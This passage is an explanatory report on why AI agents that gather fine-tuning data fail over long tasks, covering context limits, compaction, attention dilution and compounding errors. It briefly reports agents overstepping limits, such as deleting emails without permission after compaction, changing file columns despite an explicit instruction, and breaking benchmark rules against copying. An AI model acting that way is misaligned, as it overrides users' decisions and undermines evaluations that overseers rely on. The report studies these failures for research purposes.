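# Why AI agents struggle to gather training data over long tasks

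## What gathering training data asks of an agent

A large language model learns by predicting text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow an instruction or stop once it has answered. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. The results of this later stage, called *post-training*, depend heavily on which examples developers use. Finding and choosing these examples has long been slow work for people, and researchers increasingly give it to AI agents.

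An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop: it reads, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, sees the result and chooses the next step. The *harness* is the software that runs the tools and feeds their output back to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model reads everything as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. When a long job produces more text than the window holds, the harness must drop or shorten some of it.

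### One job, step by step

Suppose an agent receives a small base model, one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip on which most training runs), unrestricted internet access and ten hours. It must raise the model's score on a mathematics *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets agents tasks of this kind. The agent gets no training data or starter code, and nobody answers its questions during the run. It may not train on the test questions or their answers, alter the scoring script, or fine-tune any model but the one it received. The small model is called the *target model* to distinguish it from the agent, which is usually a much larger model and does not itself change.

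A sensible agent first finds out why the target model fails, by running the scoring script on a few questions and reading the model's answers. A base model can fail a word problem because it can't do the arithmetic, or because it does the arithmetic correctly but puts the answer where the script doesn't check. These problems need different training data. Harder worked solutions do little for a model that only gets the answer format wrong.

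The agent then searches the web and public repositories such as Hugging Face, where researchers and companies post datasets, and gets back names, descriptions and links. Descriptions are a poor guide to what a dataset contains, so the agent opens a sample of records from each promising source and checks whether the solutions are correct, whether they show their steps, and whether the problems are near the level of the benchmark.

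The agent has to convert the sources it keeps into a single format, because the training script accepts only one. One dataset may store a question and an answer in separate fields, another a whole conversation, and a third a web page with the solution somewhere in the middle. Small errors in this step can ruin the later work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fine-tuned a base model several times on very small datasets and never corrected the setting for the marker that ends a text, so the resulting model kept generating text when it should have stopped.

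The next step is filtering, where the size of the data begins to matter. At 200 tokens each, 200,000 worked solutions come to 40 million tokens, a hundred times the 400,000-token window that Rank and colleagues give for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, one of the models they tested. So an agent reads only some of the records and writes a program that keeps or discards the rest. The program might drop solutions without a final number, or problems shorter than ten words. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such a rule a *data policy*, defined as a function from a pool of candidate examples to a training set no larger than a given limit.

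The same program, or another, removes duplicates so that no example is counted several times in training. It must also remove the benchmark's own questions, which can spread between public datasets because these often copy from one another. Having test questions in the training data is called *contamination*, and it makes the final score meaningless because the target model may have memorised the answers. The usual check looks for runs of consecutive words (n-grams) that the training data shares with the test questions, so it can miss a question that has been reworded. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes a system that prepares fine-tuning data automatically and runs an n-gram check on every example it writes.

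The agent then sets the *mixture*, the proportion of the data that comes from each source. With too much simple arithmetic, the target model trains on few problems that take several steps, but most of the examples may be too hard for it if the mixture leans too heavily on competition mathematics. Training starts only after the mixture is set, and it produces a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the target model. The agent scores the checkpoint on the benchmark before deciding what to change.

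The agent works under time pressure throughout. Rank and colleagues give a condensed record of one run, on programming problems instead of mathematics. The agent collected 203,178 examples and began to train on them, but a time limit stopped the training after almost six hours, with 38 percent of the steps done. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed an error in the evaluation software, and had under an hour left when it launched a last attempt with 30,000. An agent can also keep revising without finding out what needs to change. Among the faults that Gao and colleagues list is a run in which the agent tries one training recipe after another and never looks at the questions the target model got wrong.

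### The search for a data state

Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DataMaster*, a paper that also presents an agent system for the work, give the problem a formal statement. Let T be the task, a₀ a fixed learning algorithm and B a budget of time or computing for training and evaluation. A *data state* D is everything that determines what the algorithm will learn from: the sources, the subsets chosen from them and how they combine, and the code that turns them into training input. Write E(T, a₀, D) for the performance of the model that results. The agent begins from some initial state D₀ and looks for

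D* = arg max E(T, a₀, D), where D ranges over Π_B(D₀).

The set Π_B(D₀) contains every data state that the agent can reach from D₀ within the budget, and "arg max" selects the one with the highest performance. In the running example, T is the mathematics benchmark, a₀ is a standard fine-tuning script, and B is the ten hours on one GPU. One possible D is 30,000 worked solutions from three public datasets, in proportions of six to three to one, plus the conversion and filtering programs.

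Unlike the formula, the running example lets the agent choose the learning algorithm as well as the data. A low final score may therefore come from bad data or a bad algorithm. Du and colleagues hold a₀ fixed to remove this ambiguity.

The search is open-ended because nobody can list the members of Π_B(D₀) in advance. Useful data may be in any repository or on any web page, and there are endlessly many ways to clean and cut each source. Even after the agent has found twenty usable datasets, including or excluding each one gives 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, before it considers proportions or filters. If one round of training and evaluation takes an hour, the budget allows at most ten rounds.

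An agent cannot judge much of its data without training a model on it, because an example's value depends on the target model and may depend on the rest of the mixture. A correct, well-written solution to an easy problem teaches nothing to a model that already solves such problems. The agent can check before training that a solution is correct and legible, but it has to train the model to find out whether the solution helps. Even then, as *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a training run produces one score for a whole batch, which does not show what any single sample contributed. If the agent changes its filter, sources and mixture together and the score rises, it learns little about which change to keep.

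Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, write out the loop over successive attempts, and their notation brings out something that the arg max hides. At attempt t the agent proposes data Dₜ and a training configuration cₜ, having seen evidence about the benchmark and the history of its earlier attempts. The new checkpoint is

Mₜ = Train(M₀, Dₜ; cₜ).

The subscript on M₀ means that each attempt starts again from the same base model, so nothing the target model learned in one round carries over to the next. The agent carries forward only a history of which sources it tried, what it did to them, and how the checkpoint scored. That history is text, and the agent can use it only if it is in the context window or in notes that the agent reopens. Du and colleagues' formula limits training and evaluation but has no term for reading or remembering, although they argue in prose that the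 work needs a cumulative memory. The explanation examined in the rest of this report depends largely on that missing term.

### Finding, selecting and writing

Research on these agents covers three jobs but does not name them consistently. Kang and colleagues use "curation" to mean choosing examples from a pool that the experimenters supply. *ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for assembling a dataset from the open web. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), uses "static curation" for retrieving material from existing repositories and treats selection as a separate, later stage.

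*Finding existing data* is a search problem. *DatasetResearch* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for agents that must find datasets to meet a stated demand. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) tests searches of Hugging Face with 200 requests in ordinary English. Some of these name no topic and instead ask for a dataset by its relation to a particular paper or model. The paper then uses the retrieved datasets for training, keeping the training budget and settings constant so that any difference in results comes from the datasets. An agent can fail by never finding the right source or by trusting a misleading description.

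*Selecting from a fixed pool* removes that danger. In one task from Kang and colleagues, the pool holds 665,000 examples of instructions about images, and the agent must pick 10,000. It can inspect the pool and write selection programs, but cannot change the training recipe or the evaluation. Software checks every submission for overlap with the test questions before training begins. The agent doesn't have to decide which web pages to open, and the experimenters have already put the pool into a usable format.

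*Writing new data* does not involve collecting it from a source such as the web, so its flaws do not come from there. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the agent sees one task from an existing benchmark and a record of the target model's attempts at it. It must then write a new task with its own working environment and an automatic check of the answer. The new task must be valid, differ from the original in more than surface details, and require the same kinds of decision from the target model. It must also be moderately difficult, so that the target model succeeds in at least one and at most four of six attempts.

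Actual systems combine these jobs. *AutoSFT* starts with a pool and writes examples only for the skills that the pool doesn't cover well enough. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, the agent designs the strategy while a separate, fixed model produces the worked reasoning and tool-call sequences. The mathematics example combines finding and selecting, which together with balancing and delivery make up a *data-gathering task* in the full sense. Such a task can be harder than its parts because, by the time the agent selects, its pool consists of whatever it happened to find, and hours of search results have already passed through its context window.

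So an experiment on one job is evidence about the others only if there is an argument connecting them. An agent that selects data well from a prepared pool may still be unable to cope with the open web, and an agent that fails to write tasks of the right difficulty may still be able to recognise a good dataset when it sees one.

### The argument in six premises

Zhao and colleagues compress a whole explanation of failure into the abstract of their paper. Searching, filtering and balancing are long tasks, the web is noisy, the work overwhelms the agent's limited context, the dataset suffers, and the target model trains badly on it. Spelled out, and carried one step further to its consequence for AI systems that improve AI models, the argument runs:

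1. A data-gathering task needs more text than fits in the agent's context window.
2. The agent's work gets worse as the task gets longer.
3. The web sources from which the agent draws are noisy: they contain errors, irrelevant matter, duplicates and test questions.
4. The agent's selection does not remove the noise or correct the balance of the mixture.
5. The data that the agent delivers is therefore poor.
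6. Poor data limits how far agents can improve models without human help.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. Premise 1 concerns *context exhaustion*, where the window is too small to hold everything and some information must be dropped. Premise 2 could be true even of an agent whose window never fills, if its attention to early instructions weakened or small mistakes accumulated. A larger window would therefore address the first problem but might not help with the second. Premise 1 also has a weakness, which the filtering step shows. An agent that writes a program to process 40 million tokens does not need to read them. Its window must hold only enough text to write a good program, along with a record of what the agent has tried, and the space this requires has to be measured.

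Premise 5 depends on both 3 and 4. Noisy sources don't harm an agent that filters well, and bad filtering matters less when the sources are clean, though the resulting mixture may still be poor. Premises 1 and 2 offer explanations for why selection fails, but there are others. An agent with ample room in its context may still neglect to look at samples, or settle for the first dataset that loads without an error. Zhao and colleagues argue that weaker agents fail before they complete a single round of the loop, whereas the strongest collect information from the web well enough but struggle to organise it, balance it and control its quality. If that is right, then for the strongest agents the argument depends mainly on premise 4.

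*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about databases and business analysis, gives a general reason to expect problems to spread from 4 to 5. Errors in data work rarely stay where they began. For example, a misread column leads to a wrong query, then to badly prepared data and a misleading result. Training is less sensitive to errors in one way, because a model can learn from a dataset in which some examples are wrong. How many are wrong, and in what way, again has to be measured.

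The first five premises do not establish the sixth, that poor gathering limits self-improvement. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, and they allow it outside components such as teacher models and automatic checkers. Poor gathering limits such a process only if the target model is held back by its data and the agent has no good alternative to gathering that data from the web. Zhao and colleagues offer an alternative in which the agent directs a tool that writes the examples, so their case against gathering is also a case for their own product. If the tool works, it lends some support to the earlier premises and weakens the sixth. However, people designed the tool, so an agent that depends on it is not yet improving models entirely on its own.

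## Running out of context

Whether a data-gathering task leads to context exhaustion, as premise 1 holds, is at first a matter of arithmetic.

An agent's context window must hold its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the text it is about to write, as well as the web pages it reads. If everything except the pages takes 20,000 tokens and each page takes 6,000, a 200,000-token window has room for 30 pages. A million-token window with the same reserve has room for 163. Inspecting 2,000 pages would take 12 million tokens, enough to fill the space for pages about 67 times in the smaller window and about 12 times in the larger one.

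Many current context windows are closer to the larger figure. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) lists 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and a million or slightly more for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The page length is an assumption, and real pages vary a great deal. In *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025), a search agent usually filled a 32,000-token window in 10 to 15 turns, or about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens a turn. The agent's tool delivers long pages in portions, though, so one page may take several turns.

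Cost grows faster than length. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so at every step the harness sends the whole history again. After one page the model processes 6,000 tokens, after two pages 12,000, and so on. For n pages of p tokens each, read one per step, the total is

p × n(n + 1)/2.

Thirty pages contain 180,000 tokens of text, but an agent that processes all the earlier pages again each time it reads a new one will process 2.79 million tokens. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of pages, so reading twice as many pages means processing about four times as many tokens.

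Providers reduce this cost with *prompt caching*. They store the result of processing the start of a request and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5, which has a million-token window. The table below is based on that price and, in the last column, on the assumption that repeated text costs a tenth as much.

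| Pages read | Text in the pages (tokens) | Tokens processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 180,000 | 2.79 million | $28 | $4 |
| 163 | 978,000 | 80.2 million | $802 | $89 |
| 2,000 | 12 million | 12.0 billion | $120,060 | $12,114 |

The last row is hypothetical, since it needs a context window of more than 12 million tokens. Opening several pages at each step lowers the cost proportionally. Caching also lowers the cost, but the cost of repeated text still grows with the square of the number of pages, and caching doesn't free any room in the window. Caching works only while the opening text stays the same, so if a harness deletes something early in the history, everything after it is charged at full price again.

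### What fills the window

Besides web pages, the agent in the mathematics example takes in search results, dataset descriptions, sample rows, training logs and error messages. Fifty sample solutions at 200 tokens each add 10,000 tokens. A training log with a 40-token line for each of 3,000 steps adds 120,000 if the agent prints all of it, and hardly any of those lines matter later. The agent's own reasoning adds less. Tang and colleagues found that tool output was typically 5 to 10 times as long as the text the agent wrote.

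How fast an agent's history grows depends on the model. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three long benchmarks, including part of PostTrainBench, and counted how often the history reached a set limit. With the limit at 200,000 tokens, three of the models reached it an average of five or six times per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.4. Gemini often stopped early, and its typical tool output was 26 characters long, compared with 918 for Claude Opus 4.6. With the limit at 380,000 tokens, no model averaged more than two. So jobs of this kind, which run for six to ten hours, repeatedly overflow a small context window but would seldom overflow one of a million tokens.

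Agents are more likely to run out of context when they search the open web. Tang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, a 128,000-token context window and tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Most failed runs ended at the context limit. In many of them, the agent had recognised that it did not yet have the answer and was trying to search further. Premise 1 is therefore true of some data-gathering tasks and some window sizes, and the harm depends on what the harness does when the window is full.

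### Cutting, paging and dropping

The crudest remedy is truncation, in which the harness discards the oldest messages or cuts off a tool's output after a fixed length. The oldest messages usually include the instructions, so most harnesses keep at least those. Mehta and Datta (2026) tested this milder version in *Plans Fade Fast*, using Llama-3.1-70B on text-based household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. The model succeeded in 56.7 percent of 150 runs with the full history, but in 22.0 percent when the harness kept only the standing instructions and the four latest messages.

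Mehta and Datta then had the harness keep the agent's plan as well, and success stayed at 20.7 percent. Adding reminders of the plan, triggered by a detector that read the model's internal state, raised it to 24.7 percent. Mehta and Datta call the comparison descriptive, because the versions kept different amounts of text and the surviving records are not enough to calculate error margins. The model is also old. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that keeping the plan did not close it. A plan to search four repositories and then filter is of little use to an agent that no longer has a record of which repositories it has searched.

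Paged reading loses less because the original text remains available. In Tang and colleagues' system, one tool returns a web page in portions and another searches within it, so the agent can read the beginning and decide whether to go on. But an agent that stops early misses anything further down that it had no reason to search for. For example, the fact that some of a dataset's problems come from a well-known test might appear only in a note at the very end of its description.

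Tang and colleagues mainly propose dropping old tool results. They noticed that a result mostly influences the agent's next decision and has little effect on later ones. Their harness therefore keeps everything the agent wrote, but once five tool results have accumulated, it replaces the earliest with a short notice that the agent can run the tool again. A 32,000-token window then lasts for nearly 100 turns. The model they trained to work this way answered 33.5 percent of BrowseComp's English questions, almost 20 percentage points more than the best earlier open-source agent. They also trained it on unusually hard questions of their own, so window management accounts for only part of the gain.

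After the harness drops a page from context, the agent keeps only what it wrote about the page at the time. If it wrote "looks fine, moving on", the evidence for that judgement is lost. The agent can fetch the page again, but this uses the page's tokens a second time, and a live web page may have changed.

### Compaction

Commercial agents usually avoid running out of context through *compaction*, which replaces part of the history with a summary. The harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, typically when the history fills 90 to 95 percent of the window. The agent then continues in a fresh context containing the summary. *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on agents that work over many steps, prints one such instruction, which includes the warning that "anything you leave out is gone for good".

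The harness often keeps the complete record on disk, so it could write a new summary from the full history whenever the agent needed one. But Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning a history of 800,000 tokens into a summary of 100,000 would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5, and that writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore build each summary on the previous one, so an omission in the first carries over into all the rest.

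The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that if a harness waits until the window is nearly full, the agent will already have worked for many steps with stale and mistaken text in its context. If the harness compacts at fixed intervals instead, it may interrupt a subtask, such as comparing two datasets, and erase information the agent was using.

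Measurements of the harm from compaction seem to conflict. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes search, coding and office tasks that an agent reliably solves, compresses the history to 10 percent of its length partway through, and lets the agent continue. Success then averaged 56.7 percent, ranging from 46.0 to 68.5 percent depending on which model wrote the summary. Salle and colleagues found hardly any effect on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose scores stayed about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, even though GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 summaries per run at the lower limit.

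A smaller context limit did lower the scores of the older GPT-5.3-Codex. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, it scored 0.38 with a limit of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 and above. GPT-5.4's score also fell, from 0.59 to 0.43, when a smaller model wrote the summaries.

Part of the conflict probably comes from how much the agent can recover after a compaction. Salle and colleagues used benchmarks with a fixed goal, where the agent's work accumulates in files. The agent can reopen its programs and notes after a compaction, so the summary doesn't need to contain much. They also cite a compacting agent built on GPT-5 that scored 70.5 on a web-search benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input.

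Data gathering involves both. The records and the filtering programs are on disk, where another program can count them. But an agent also forms judgements as it reads, for example that one source has careless solutions or that another copies a third, and these exist only in its context unless it writes them down. The results on PostTrainBench, the closest of the three benchmarks to data gathering, varied too much for Salle and colleagues to tell whether the compaction limit mattered.

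### The source that comes back

Five hours into its run, the mathematics agent might have opened 40 datasets and rejected 31, one of them because it contained reworded versions of the benchmark's test questions. If the harness then compacts the history, the summary could list the nine sources in use, the number of examples, the latest score and the next step, finding more multi-step problems. The summary could be accurate but still omit the list of rejected sources.

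So the agent searches for such problems, and the contaminated dataset appears near the top of the results, with a description that matches what the agent is looking for. At best, the agent wastes time and tokens rejecting it again. Otherwise, it samples different rows, sees nothing wrong and adds the data. The n-gram check misses the reworded questions, the target model's score rises, and the agent mistakes this for progress. In the benchmark by Rank and colleagues, a language model judge checks for contamination. If it finds any, the run receives the score of the untrained base model.

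In an experiment close to this case, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Anthropic's compaction service to summarise them. They told the service that the summary would be used only to decide whether a given address had been on the list. They then asked the model 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list. With the full list in context, the model got 2 percent wrong. After compaction, it got between 50.5 and 55.5 percent wrong in three trials, which is no better than guessing.

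The test was severe because the summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. At that size, even the minimum error rate given by the paper's formula is about 26 percent. A list of 31 rejected datasets is far easier to keep. An address took up about 33 tokens in this experiment, so the whole list needs roughly 1,000 tokens, which would fit in any reasonable summary. But the model writing the summary may leave the list out because the next step doesn't seem to need it.

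Models often leave out this kind of information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted standing instructions from a user into long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and compressed the histories with several methods. On average, 17 percent of the instructions remained. In a separate trial, an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 after compaction. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

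Most of the summarising models in that study were small. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, kept up to 98 percent of the instructions in one setting but only 6.7 percent in another.

Frontier models do better, though unevenly. Salle and colleagues studied ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the models had explicit instructions to include constraints. In records of real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2 percent of users' requests about what to build and 36.8 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone, a category that would include "Do not train on the test questions."

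When an agent cheats and its compaction summary omits the rule it broke, compaction is not necessarily the cause. In the ProgramBench runs, agents that broke the rules had begun to do so before the first compaction. The cheating may also explain the omission, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden shortcut may have little reason to restate the rule.

These losses are fairly easy to prevent. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instruction into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. This preserved over 90 percent of the instructions, and the agent's answers complied with 93 to 96 percent of them. An agent could similarly keep a file of rejected datasets and the reasons for rejecting them, and use a search program that checks the file before showing results.

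### Letting the agent choose what to keep

The company Chroma (2026) built part of that safeguard into Context-1, a search model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It finds documents and passes them to a larger model, which writes the answer. The harness records every passage the agent has come across and excludes it from later searches. After each turn, it displays how many tokens the agent has used. The agent has a tool for removing passages it judges irrelevant. Past a certain point, the harness blocks every other tool until the agent removes something or finishes.

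Chroma trained gpt-oss-20b for this job. The accuracy of the model's removals rose from 82 to 94 percent, and the share of tasks in which it delivered a document containing the answer rose from 54 to 80 percent. On average, it still came across more of the relevant documents (74 percent) than it delivered (64 percent). If the agent removes a passage by mistake, later searches won't return it, because the harness treats it as already seen.

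*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes VISTA, a system that lets an agent recover text it has removed from its context. VISTA divides the history into numbered blocks and shows the agent each block's size and age, and how much room remains. The agent can archive a block, which moves the exact text to a file and leaves a short description and the file's location in the context. The agent can read the file to get the text back.

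A short proof in the same paper explains why recovery matters. Let the history contain N independent blocks of k bits each, and let the prompt have room for only B bits, fewer than Nk. Only after compression does the agent learn which block it must reproduce exactly. If it can't recover anything, its chance of success is at most

B/(Nk) + 1/k.

With room for a tenth of the material and blocks of 1,000 bits, that comes to 10.1 percent, however well the model summarises. An agent that can reopen the archive always succeeds if the instruction, the list of blocks and one recovered block fit in the prompt.

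Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks whose histories can reach about a million tokens. Gemini-3-Flash solved 17 of them in a plain harness and 38 with VISTA, without further training. Many of the original failures therefore came from how the plain harness handled context, since the same model could do the tasks. An archive still has a weakness that the proof doesn't address, because the proof assumes the agent knows which block to look for. An agent that has forgotten it rejected a dataset has no reason to open the file that records this, unless the description left in the context mentions the rejection.

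Another approach is to let software work out the rules for managing context. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) presents ContextEvo, a system that examines records of finished runs and reconstructs what was in the model's context at important decisions. Where information may have been missing or buried, ContextEvo edits the context at that point and samples the decision again to test whether the agent chooses differently. It then uses the results to rewrite the harness's rules, without changing the model.

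After two rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 41.7 to 45.3 percent on long terminal tasks, from 64.6 to 71.7 percent on software engineering and from 82.2 to 88.5 percent on difficult web searches. These scores include the tasks ContextEvo derived its rules from. On the tasks held back for evaluation, the gains were 4.6, 3.1 and 3.0 percentage points.

Scores sometimes differed much more between existing harnesses. On the same web searches, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 19.0 percent in one harness and 60.1 percent in another. Harnesses also differ in their tools and instructions, so context management may not explain the whole gap.

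### Dividing the work among agents

A system can also spread the text over several context windows. *AutoData* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with eight agents that collect web data. Four research agents plan the job, browse the sources, run auxiliary tools such as file converters, and write a blueprint for the collection. Three more turn the blueprint into a program, debug and run it, and validate the data it collects. The eighth, a manager, decides which agent works next.

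In many such systems, every agent receives every message. AutoData sends a message only to the agents whose role requires it, so the plan goes to the other researchers and the manager but not to the programmers. It stores bulky material, such as a web page's source code, in a shared cache. The agents receive a short identifier and fetch the material only if they need it.

The program reduces context use the most, because the agents read only enough pages to learn how a site is laid out and the program visits the rest. Most of the 12 million tokens in the opening example would therefore never enter a context window. Ma and colleagues report that AutoData outperformed the systems they compared it with, including on their own benchmark, Instruct2DS. A typical Instruct2DS request is for all the papers that a conference accepted in a given year, and a program can collect the correct answer by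 rule. Choosing data that will improve a target model instead requires judgement about the content, which an agent has to form from samples before a program can apply it.

Dividing the work among agents can lose information, much as compaction does, because each agent knows only what the others put in their messages. If the browsing agent notices that two sites carry the same problems but the blueprint doesn't mention it, the programming agents will collect both sets. Groups of agents also use more tokens. Chroma cites internal tests by Anthropic in which a group of agents did 90 percent better than a single Claude Opus 4 on research tasks. In those tests, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance, so much of the group's advantage may come from reading more.

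### Whether larger windows are enough

Context windows have become so large that waiting for the next increase may seem simpler than any of these remedies, and some evidence supports this. When Chroma gave several frontier models 200,000 tokens instead of 24,000 and took away the tool for removing passages, nearly all of their search scores improved. On questions about company filings, GPT-5.2 went from 0.65 to 0.80 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.82 to 0.90. According to Chroma, one reason is that models tend to finish too early when they are under constant pressure to remove text or finish. Salle and colleagues' counts also suggest that a million-token window mostly removes the problem for jobs that produce a few hundred thousand tokens.

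A larger context window may not be enough for larger jobs. A window of more than 12 million tokens would hold the 2,000 pages, but reading them one at a time would cost about $12,000 at the prices assumed above, even with caching. Agents also tend to use the extra room, and the models in Chroma's test made more searches and retrieved more documents when space was less limited. The quality of a model's work can fall well before its window is full.

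If the agent instead reads each page in a fresh context and keeps a 100-token note on it, it processes the pages only once, which costs about $120, and writing the notes costs about $10 more. The 2,000 notes take up 200,000 tokens, which fit easily in a million-token window. The agent then depends on those notes, so they have to record the sources it rejected and why, as well as the sources it kept.

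## Worse work as the task gets longer

*Context degradation* is a decline in the quality of a model's work as its context grows, even while the window still has room. Unlike context exhaustion, it may get worse with a larger window, because the agent can keep working with more old text in its context. Premise 2 also covers the simpler problem that a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, which would be true even if the model read a million tokens as well as it read a thousand.

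### How extra text does harm

A language model draws on its context through *attention*. Before it produces each token, it computes a relevance score for every earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose one relevant token scores s and n other tokens all score zero. The relevant token's weight is then

e^s / (e^s + n).

If s is 10, the relevant token gets 69 percent of the weight among 10,000 others, 18 percent among 100,000 and 2 percent among a million. A real model computes many such sets of weights and can learn to score relevant text further above the rest, so the calculation shows why length might hurt performance but not by how much.

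Text that resembles the relevant passage does more harm than unrelated text. A second token that also scored 10 would get as much weight as the relevant one. By its fifth hour, the mathematics agent may have read forty similarly worded dataset descriptions, and it can easily attribute one dataset's fault to another.

How well a model uses a fact also depends on where the fact appears in its input. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and up to 30 documents, and varied the position of the one document that contained the answer. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. With the answer in the middle of 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents. An agent's history has the instructions at the beginning and the latest tool result at the end, so most of what the agent has found is in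 the middle.

*Context Rot* (Chroma, 2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks with increasingly long inputs. The models became less reliable as the input grew, especially when it contained passages that were on topic but did not answer the question.

Newer models reason at length before they answer, and extra text also affects that reasoning. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models with a long extra input in their context wrote shorter reasoning on hard mathematics problems and checked their work less often. Accuracy rose when the researchers appended an instruction to check everything again, and it rose more when they kept the same reasoning but also removed the long input.

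### Larger surroundings, same instructions

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents on tasks whose instructions stay the same while the amount of material around them grows. In one task, the agent collects final-exam dates from a course website and from emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers add courses, announcements and irrelevant emails until the material the agent needs to read grows from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. They ran five versions of each of 15 tasks at each size, and a script marked each result right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three models completed.

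| Model (context window in tokens) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200,000) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (400,000) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050,000) | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

At the largest size, the material did not fit in Claude's context window, so that result reflects both worse work and running out of room. Gemini had room to spare, since its runs with 128,000 tokens of material averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window. That average is also smaller than the material, so many runs must have ended before the agent had read everything.

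Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that had to find every product in an online store that met certain criteria. It fetched the first page of 100 products, found no match and stopped as if it had seen the whole catalogue, which held more than 200 products. In another run, an agent read a machine's vibration correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. A third agent changed the column names of a file despite an explicit instruction not to. Any of these mistakes could spoil a dataset.

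The decline in the table has two possible causes, though. Larger surroundings put more text in the context, and they also contain more exams to record, where a single wrong entry fails the task.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses software to play out a guessing game in which a player identifies a hidden Pokémon from clues about its attributes. A model then answers questions about the record of the game. With records of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2 percent of questions correctly when the evidence for an answer spanned about 540 tokens, 47.3 percent when it spanned about 2,000, 36.0 percent at about 3,000, and 25.3 percent at about 11,400. These groups of questions also differ in other ways, so the span of the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

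Total length also mattered. With records of a million tokens, GPT-4.1's average score fell below 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's below 40, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. Models did better with familiar names. When Fang and colleagues replaced the Pokémon and their attributes with arbitrary codes, almost every model's score fell to nearly zero on the task of working out which candidates satisfied all the clues.

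These models all date from 2025, and current ones probably score higher, but the pattern is still useful for deciding which jobs to keep out of the context. For example, the hardest group of questions included searches for duplicates in long tool output, and an agent can have a program do those searches.

### When every item must be right

Suppose an agent has to get 100 items right and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 100 right in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of runs. At 99.9 percent per item, the figure is 90 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete without a mistake with probability s is about

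H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The horizon H for an even chance of success is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times as long. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on work where completeness counts. Agents must answer each of its 200 questions with a table. One table lists every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, with its date, city and venue, and has 533 rows. Answers average about 2,000 cells for the Chinese questions and 940 for the English ones. The benchmark scores individual cells by F1, which combines the share of the agent's cells that are correct with the share of the correct cells that it found. It also counts the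 tables that are entirely right.

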